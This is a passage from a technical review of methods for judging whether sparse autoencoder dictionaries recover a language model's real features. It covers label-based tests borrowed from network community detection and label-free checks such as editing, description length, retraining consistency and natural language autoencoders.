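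The karate club shows both outcomes. Starting from the two factions, the plain and degree-corrected versions both first move a single member. The degree-corrected version then stops because it has reached its best division. The plain version stays there for a while and then jumps to the split between leaders and followers.

In the law firm's friendship network, the path from the office labels to the best communities passed through one intermediate optimum, while the path from the law-school labels passed through none. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is more closely tied to the network's large-scale organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, in which office was highly significant for friendship and law school was not ($p$ = 0.134). An irrelevant label could also produce a path with no intermediate optimum, because it doesn't form an optimum that the search has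 to leave. The second test is therefore easier to interpret for labels that have already passed the first.

The malaria networks are a better example of what the second test adds. Labels for the genes' promoter sequences, which help control when a gene is active, were highly significant in both the first and the sixth network. But in the sixth, the path from these labels didn't move away from them until a much higher value of $\theta$ than in the first. The labels were therefore closer to a stable division of the sixth network, which the p-values alone didn't show.

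### Freeing latents from their labels

A version for features could start with a dictionary in which each latent has the direction of one label. The encoder chooses which latents fire, but it can't change their directions until they are free. Training then minimises

$$J = E + cq$$

where $E$ is the average squared error of the reconstruction, $q$ is the number of freed latents and $c$ is the cost of freeing one. We lower $c$ in steps and record the error on fresh activations. The total number of latents and the number active at once have to stay fixed. Otherwise the error could fall just because the dictionary had more to work with.

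A toy case shows what the paths might look like. It has four equally common activations, (3, 2), (3, −2), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). The dictionary has two latents. Only one can be active at a time, and it always adds its whole vector. The best dictionary uses the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which capture the sign of the first coordinate and leave an error of 4.

We can start from three different sets of labels:

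- **Noisy labels for the first coordinate.** Annotators label the sign of the first coordinate but make some mistakes, which pull the averages in to (2, 0) and (−1, 0).
- **Accurate labels for the second coordinate.** The averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2).
- **Irrelevant labels.** Both averages are (0, 0).

| Latents freed | Noisy labels, first coordinate | Accurate labels, second coordinate | Irrelevant labels |
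|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 9 | 13 |
| One | 4.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With noisy labels, each freed latent reduces the error by itself. The first becomes free when the penalty falls below 2 and the second when it falls below 0.5. In a dictionary with hundreds of latents, many small steps like these would look like a steady improvement.

With labels for the second coordinate, freeing only one latent doesn't help. If it moves to (3, 0), the other latent has to cover both activations on the left, and the average error rises to 10.5. The error therefore stays at 9 until the penalty per freed latent falls below 2.5, when freeing both latents together reduces the error by more than the total penalty. The labels are accurate and describe real structure, but the best dictionary of this size captures different structure.

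The irrelevant labels produce no plateau either, because each latent helps by itself. Only the high starting error distinguishes them from the noisy labels. This supports the suspicion about the law-school path and is another reason to run the shuffling test first.

Unlike communities in the SBM, features can overlap, so a dictionary can represent both coordinates at once. A dictionary with four latents, two of them active at a time, could use (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) and reconstruct every activation perfectly. Labels for the second coordinate would then be correct, and the conflict would disappear. A jump may therefore reflect the size or sparsity of the dictionary more than the model, so one would have to repeat the test with several sizes and sparsities.

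In a real language model, the labels would cover only a small part of each activation, so the dictionary would also need latents that are free from the start. If a label fits badly, these free latents might represent what it was meant to cover, and the label's own latent would stop firing. The path would then look flat even though the dictionary no longer used the label, so it is important to record how often each fixed latent fires.

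### When training gets stuck

A flat stretch could also mean that the search failed to find a better dictionary. In the toy case, suppose we free both latents at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and train by small adjustments. Each latent is already at the average of the activations it covers, so any small move increases the error. Training would stay at an error of 9, although 4 is possible, and we would wrongly conclude that the labels were optimal.

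Peel and colleagues avoided a similar problem by starting each search from the best SBM communities, with all nodes free, instead of from the labels. The equivalent for features would be to train an ordinary SAE first, then start some runs from it and others from the labels at every penalty value, using several random seeds and keeping the run with the lowest $J$. A plateau that persists in the best of these runs is more likely to reflect the activations than failed training. We still couldn't be certain, because nobody can check every possible dictionary.

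The latents at the free end of the path may not be correct either. Freed latents could lower the reconstruction error through absorption or over-splitting, and the path would then lead away from correct labels. To detect this, one could insert the reconstructions into the model at each step and record whether the model's behaviour improves as the error falls.

### The closest existing methods

Several published methods use labels in training, but they don't release latents one by one. In AlignSAE, Yang and colleagues reserved one latent for each of their six relations and left 10,000 others free. They report that applying strong supervision before the unlabelled training has settled can lead to a degenerate solution. AlignSAE starts with an unlabelled dictionary and moves towards the labels, which is the reverse of what the neoSBM does.

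The reserved latents work well for controlling GPT-2's answers. Switching from one relation's latent to another's changed the answer as intended 94.8% of the time. But the training penalises correlation between the reserved latents and the free ones, which discourages the free latents from representing the relations in some other way. The result can't show how an SAE would have divided up the relations without labels. Gradually reducing the weight of the label terms and checking whether the reserved latents keep their meaning would come close to the proposed test.

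*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) specifies exactly which latents are active for each prompt before training. It uses the numbers that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from a prompt. Each concept, such as blond hair or a hat, has a block of 10 latents that is active only if the prompt contains the concept. Training on about 1,500 prompts then finds the decoder and the values of the latents.

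Those values are the same in every prompt, so a concept always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. This makes the method nearly equivalent to the least-squares dictionary that Makelov and colleagues recommend. The method corresponds to the start of the proposed path, where every latent still has its label. The researchers changed hair colour by swapping one concept for another. The swap worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though such edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture. This is good evidence that the labels are useful for editing, but without freeing some latents, we can't tell whether another dictionary would fit better.

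Parisini and colleagues compare label directions with SAE directions after training, and look for contradictions. Take two labels and one SAE latent. If the latent is similar to both labels, one would expect the labels to be similar to each other. If they are opposed instead, the three are "frustrated". In general, this happens when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

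where $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the two labels, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are their similarities to the latent. For example, if $Z_{12}$ is −0.5, $S_1$ is 0.6 and $S_2$ is 0.7, then the product $S_1 S_2$ is 0.42, which has the opposite sign. The strength of the frustration for a pair of labels is the largest such product, ignoring its sign, over all the latents that contradict the pair.

They tried this on a model trained to detect sarcasm in news headlines, using labels for positive and negative sentiment. These two labels are opposed, but the sentiment's intensity rises with both. When they added intensity as a third label, the frustration between the first two fell. They found a similar effect in a model that distinguishes gulls from terns. As in their simulated worlds, the effect appeared only when they gave more weight to directions that matter for the task.

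This is useful but weak evidence that a comparison with SAE latents can reveal a gap in a set of labels, which is close to the purpose of the second test. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, from 10 rounds of cross-validation whose training data overlapped. The researchers also chose the missing concept because they knew it conflicted with the other two, so the method has yet to find a missing concept that nobody had in mind.

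It makes sense to try both proposed tests first on artificial activations, because a researcher can choose the true features. The researcher could then create noisy labels for those features, accurate labels for some competing structure, and random labels. The shuffling test should reject only the random labels. Among the labels that pass, only those for the competing structure should produce a plateau followed by a jump. If the tests can't distinguish these cases when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust them on a language model.

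## Judging a decomposition without labels

Both network tests need labels to start from, so they are little help with features that nobody has thought to label. Researchers can instead check a dictionary by editing the model, measuring how compactly the dictionary describes activations, retraining the dictionary from a new random start, or translating activations into text and back. A wrong dictionary can pass any one of these tests, so researchers need to know which mistakes each test can catch.

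### Rebuilding, deleting and editing

In the name task, Makelov and colleagues used several tests that don't require any latent to match a label. The sufficiency test replaces activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures how much of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name remains. The necessity test deletes what the dictionary captures and keeps the rest. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average reconstruction, the new activation is

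$$x' = \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

If the dictionary captures everything the task needs, this should harm the model as much as replacing the whole activation with its average.

A dictionary built from labels did well on both tests. SAEs trained on sentences from the name task (task SAEs) did significantly worse, though not disastrously. SAEs trained on ordinary web text (full-distribution SAEs) did even worse.

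Passing these tests doesn't show that a dictionary has the right features. For example, a dictionary made of the individual neurons rebuilds every activation perfectly, so it passes both tests, but it doesn't separate anything.

The editing test is harder to pass in this way. Let $x$ be the activation for a sentence whose answer is Mary, and $y$ the activation for the same sentence with Anna instead. A search picks a set $R$ of latents to remove from $x$ and a set $A$ of latents to add from $y$, with at most $k$ latents in total, to minimise

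$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in R} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in A} z'_j d_j - y \Big\|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are its values in the two sentences. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a greedy algorithm. They then counted how often the edited activation led to the same prediction as $y$. Because the search is run separately for each sentence, a dictionary can use "Mary, first" in one and "Mary, second" in another.

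To catch edits that replace most of an activation by swapping a single latent, the researchers gave each latent a weight, which is its share of the reconstruction:

$$w_i = \frac{z_i d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - c)}{\|\hat{x} - c\|^2}$$

The weights add up to 1. If the answer, the repeated name and the order contribute vectors of equal length at right angles, each has a weight of 1/3. Changing the answer should then remove a weight of 1/3, but in a dictionary with one latent for every possible sentence, the same change removes a weight of 1.

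Each edit requires swapping only one feature in the labelled dictionary. Changing two to six latents in the task SAEs was enough to edit the order and, to a small extent, the answer. The full-distribution SAEs often required changing 32 or more latents for a statistically significant effect, and their edits often removed nearly all the weight.

The full-distribution SAEs' editing scores were only about as good as those of task SAEs whose directions stayed random, so the scores are no evidence that the full-distribution SAEs had found the right directions. They may still have learned something, because the random ones had the advantage of training on the name task.

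People also still choose the behaviour to edit, so a dictionary gets no credit for features that affect anything else.

### Effects predicted from the weights

An intervention is more convincing if someone predicted its effect beforehand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes such predictions from a model's weights, without text or labels. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a latent's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the latent would make more likely.

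One study counts a latent as having a token-level meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models met all three criteria. This share depends on the threshold for each criterion, which the study set at the median for one layer.

They then switched off passing latents and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. For comparison, they switched off failing latents that were active at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones.

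The weights do predict real effects, but a flawed latent can have predictable effects too. The absorbed latent for "short" in Gemma-2-2B would probably pass the test, since its top tokens are likely to be spellings of "short". Failing the test doesn't prove that a latent is flawed either, because the latent might control which earlier words the model attends to without favouring any particular token. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that almost no latents passed when they looked at output tokens, but many did when they looked at the input tokens that would activate them.

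### Held-out links

Network scientists can test the communities an algorithm finds by hiding some of the network's links. In *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset did this with 16 algorithms on 572 real networks. They ran each algorithm on the remaining links and measured how well its communities predicted the hidden links (link prediction) and the remaining ones (link description).

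An algorithm that does well on the remaining links but badly on the removed ones has overfitted, and one that does badly on both has underfitted. For example, a stochastic block model that puts every node in its own group can record each remaining link exactly, but it gives every removed link a probability of zero.

Many of the algorithms overfitted. The best general method was a stochastic block model that chose its groups by minimum description length, although specialised methods beat it on some networks. The ranking used no metadata.

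For a dictionary, the nearest equivalent to link prediction is measuring reconstruction error on fresh activations. This would expose a dictionary that had memorised its training data, but not one whose wrong directions also work on new data. The three SAE designs had this second problem, since they explained about two thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features. Link prediction has a similar limit, because the karate club's factions and its split between leaders and followers are both real patterns, and either could help predict a hidden friendship.

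### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to SAEs. Imagine sending activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each activation, you send which latents are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ of the $D$ latents are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the number of bits is at most about

$$L_0 (B + \log_2 D)$$

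One SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average per token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, so the total is about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is much shorter, though its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

The paper also considers a dictionary with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens and gives its description length as 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation multiplies two numbers that the formula adds. Identifying the passage takes about 1,999 bits and specifying the value takes 7, for a total of about 2,006. The SAE still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller than the paper reports.

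Counting bits can give a better answer than counting active latents. Suppose two independent features are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or it could have three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both". If we record only whether each latent is active, and record each one separately, the costs are:

| | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
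| Three latents | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Adding the unnecessary third latent improves sparsity, but the true features, A and B, give a shorter description length. This result depends on how often A and B occur together. If they occur together 8% of the time, the three latents take only 0.69 bits and score better on both measures, even though A and B are still the true features.

Absorption can also shorten the description. In an artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, a feature active on 5% of inputs always accompanies one active on 25%. The correct dictionary needs 1.10 bits and the absorbed one 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the code records the rarer latent only when the common one is active. The correct dictionary then needs only 0.99 bits, but so does the absorbed dictionary with the best possible code, so we can't use description length to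 choose between them.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments, and sparser ones had latents that looked like whole digits. This is encouraging, but it still relies on people's judgment that strokes are the most sensible parts of a digit.

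### Training again from a new start

If a dictionary describes features that are really in the model, we might expect a second training run to find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia-160M. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

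Other studies found more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) calculated the MCC between two runs instead of between one run and the truth. It reached 0.80 on language model activations.

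These numbers aren't directly comparable. An MCC of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match, and the studies used different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU ones in their tests, but Song and colleagues recommend TopK for consistency.

Song and colleagues also tested whether agreement between runs tracks correctness. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at once. Agreement between runs rose and fell with similarity to the true directions, and the two ended at about the same value. Each SAE in that comparison had as many latents as there were true features, a number nobody knows for a language model.

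A wrong dictionary can also be consistent. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gives the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty, so the same mistake may appear in every run with the same penalty. Two SAEs can resemble each other because they started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, shared one random seed.

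A latent isn't necessarily wrong just because other runs lack it. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its best match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, but a language model using the latent's description scored 0.865 at predicting where it would fire.

One explanation, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is that the latents that almost never reappeared individually still covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The separate and pair dictionaries for GPT-2's names show how this can happen. They rebuild the same activations, but the cosine similarity between "Mary or Anna" and Mary can be as low as 0.58. By the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries would share no name latents.

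The latents that didn't recur also mattered less to reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents. Many of the latents that didn't recur responded to fragments of words. Recurrence is therefore more informative for a whole region of activation space than for a single latent, and it's useful to measure it for both.

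### A theory that predicts recurrence

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive predictions about recurrence from the assumption that a model builds every representation by adding at most $K$ directions from one large dictionary, whose members they call atoms. Under their main uniqueness theorem, a second dictionary that rebuilds every representation exactly must be the same as the first if it uses fewer than $K$ directions per representation, or if it is smaller than the first and uses fewer than $2K$.

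The theorem requires the atoms to occur in every combination of $K$, with strengths that vary freely. In the name task, the separate dictionary has three latents active at once and the fused one has two, yet both rebuild the same activations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the task doesn't meet its requirements. Each sentence has only one answer, and the features always have the same strength. A model could therefore have unique features in general but several equally good descriptions on a narrow task.

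Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Under further conditions, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Very large SAEs should recover both general features and their special cases.

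They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

The third prediction needed labels, such as "this text starts with 'a'". The best latent for that label detected 96% of the texts starting with "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24% in one with 2,048 latents, and 95% in the largest. When the researchers let smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest, the dip disappeared. This suggests such gaps may often result from too strict a sparsity limit.

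The theory has passed a test it could have failed, but only on embedding models. The results also don't prove that atoms exist, because all the SAEs had the same design and objective and could share mistakes as well as correct features. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model learned.

### Controlling false discoveries

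With thousands of latents, some will appear to be related to almost anything. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but contains no extra information about the outcome. A classifier then gets both the real latents and the knockoffs. For each latent,

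$$W = |\text{weight of the latent}| - |\text{weight of its knockoff}|$$

If a latent adds nothing, $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 latents with $W$ of at least 0.158. Meeting that target required that at most 11 latents have a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

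Enkhbayar tested latents against whether people had labelled a sentence positive or negative, which is narrower than the test of whether features are real that the title suggests. A latent for French nouns would probably fail even if the model used it constantly. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, although latents can't be negative and are often exactly zero.

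Researchers could replace the human labels with the model's own probability for some next token as the outcome. Latents with random directions might still pass if they carried information about that token. The method can limit false discoveries about which latents predict an outcome, but it doesn't test whether the dictionary divides the activations correctly.

### Recognising a pattern without naming it

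The intruder test by Paulo and Belrose needs no labels or descriptions, because readers only have to spot the passage that doesn't activate a latent. In the published version, which covered 105 latents, readers were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time for passages that activated a latent most strongly. About one latent in seven scored below 30%, not far above guessing.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores. People usually did slightly better. Paulo and Belrose welcome this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't find. But it also means that the model would probably miss unfamiliar features, as people do, which is a drawback for anyone looking for them.

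A dictionary can also pass for the wrong reason, because people see patterns even in the sentences that activate random directions. A high score shows that a latent picks out similar passages, not that the model uses the similarity. A latent that mixes two features could score highly if one feature is much more common than the other.

### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The score is the share of variance explained:

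$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

The score was about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end. It doesn't necessarily measure the share of an activation that words can express, because the training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable by training the model on summaries first and then penalising it for drifting too far from that starting point. The descriptions still sometimes included false details about the input.

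Descriptions can also score well by quoting the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens instead of a description scored 0.64, while the full NLA scored about 0.8. The full NLA therefore explained only about 44% of the variance that quotation left unexplained. The researchers don't currently consider this a major problem, because the NLA's scores on other evaluations held up.

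*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a related warning that testing a description by its predictions can't show whether it describes what a direction does or something that merely accompanies it. Interventions can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of an activation where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related changes. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time.

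The text may fail to recover some of the variance because the description is too short or the models need more training, so the unrecovered variance isn't evidence of features beyond human concepts. A high score doesn't rule out such features either, since omitting a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance would barely lower the score.

### Studying a feature before anyone can describe it

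Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to look for such features directly. Researchers would first find a structure that recurs across prompts and data sets, then change it and measure the effect, and only then try to describe it. They must define the effect in advance, but it needn't have a familiar meaning. For example, it could be a change in how often the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

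Under the proposal, researchers would, as controls, compare the intervention with random directions of the same size and check that it hadn't merely made the text less fluent. They would also find candidates in one dataset and test them in another. Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the results are if the candidate has a specific effect than if it doesn't.

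Separate data matters because there are so many candidates. Suppose only one latent in 10,000 has some unusual effect, and testing one latent gives a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of the effect. The probability that this latent has the effect is still only about 0.2%.

To count as a xeno-representation, a candidate would also need to be hard to describe but have stable activity and effects. A latent that combines several ordinary features could meet all of these conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found one in an SAE with 4,096 latents that responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and transformations in mathematics. In a much larger SAE, separate latents covered these meanings. Anyone who finds a stable latent that is hard to describe should therefore check whether a larger SAE splits it into familiar features.

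Pierucci and colleagues present this as a programme for future work, and they report no results from it.

### Combining the evidence

The table combines these tests with the label tests. "Relevant" means the labels describe activations better than suitably shuffled labels do. "Null" means random directions or an untrained model. No study has tested the table as a whole, so it is a proposal for how to weigh the evidence.

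| Labels relevant? | Label match | Intervention | Recurrence | Beats null? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | Latents have specific effects | High | Yes | Irrelevant labels |
| Yes | Low for one latent, high for a few together | Latents have specific, different effects | High | Yes | Labels and features capture different real structure |
| Yes | Low, even for several latents | Label direction has an effect that the latents can't reproduce | Any | Any | The method failed |
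| No, for all labels tried | Low | No specific effects | Low | No | **Ambiguous:** no structure, or the method failed |
| Yes | Good except for unexplained gaps | Both the latents and the label direction have effects | High | Yes | **Ambiguous:** different structure, or absorption |
| Yes | Low | Latents have effects mainly as a group | High only for the space they cover | Yes | **Ambiguous:** several valid descriptions, or arbitrary splitting |

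Further experiments could settle some ambiguous cases. If a feature seems to be absent, researchers could add a known direction to some of the activations and retrain the SAE. If the SAE doesn't find the added direction, its failure to find other features is weak evidence that they are absent. When a latent doesn't fire on some examples that fit its label, researchers can check whether the model uses the general direction in those examples, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Arbitrary splitting is harder to rule out, but it becomes less likely if the separate latents have different effects.

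Here is how the evidence looks for Othello-GPT with the original colour labels, and for a dictionary of random directions for Gemma-2-2B:

| | Othello-GPT, black and white | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels relevant? | Yes, but only to a nonlinear probe | Yes, as a trained SAE predicts them well |
| Label match | 75.0% for a linear probe | 0.69, against 0.72 for a trained SAE |
| Intervention | Adding "mine" directions cuts errors from 2.72 to 0.10 | 0.55, against 0.72 for a trained SAE |
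| Recurrence | "Mine" and "yours" also work in models trained on variant rules | Almost none expected with a new seed |
| Beats null? | Yes, by a wide margin for the nonlinear probe | No, since it is itself the null |

The Othello evidence suggests that the labels and features capture different real structure. The shuffling test could still have indicated, wrongly, that the colours were irrelevant, but that result would at least not have implied that the method was at fault.

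The method is at fault for the random directions, but the label score alone hardly shows it. Editing shows a clearer difference. Retraining should show the clearest one, because two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so almost none would reach 0.7.

The chess SAEs' latents for configurations of pieces could be features of the model or a way for the SAE to reduce its sparsity penalty. Either kind could recur with every new seed, so recurrence can't tell them apart. Someone would have to change a latent that fires when there is both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, and check whether the model's moves respond to the combination or only to each piece separately.
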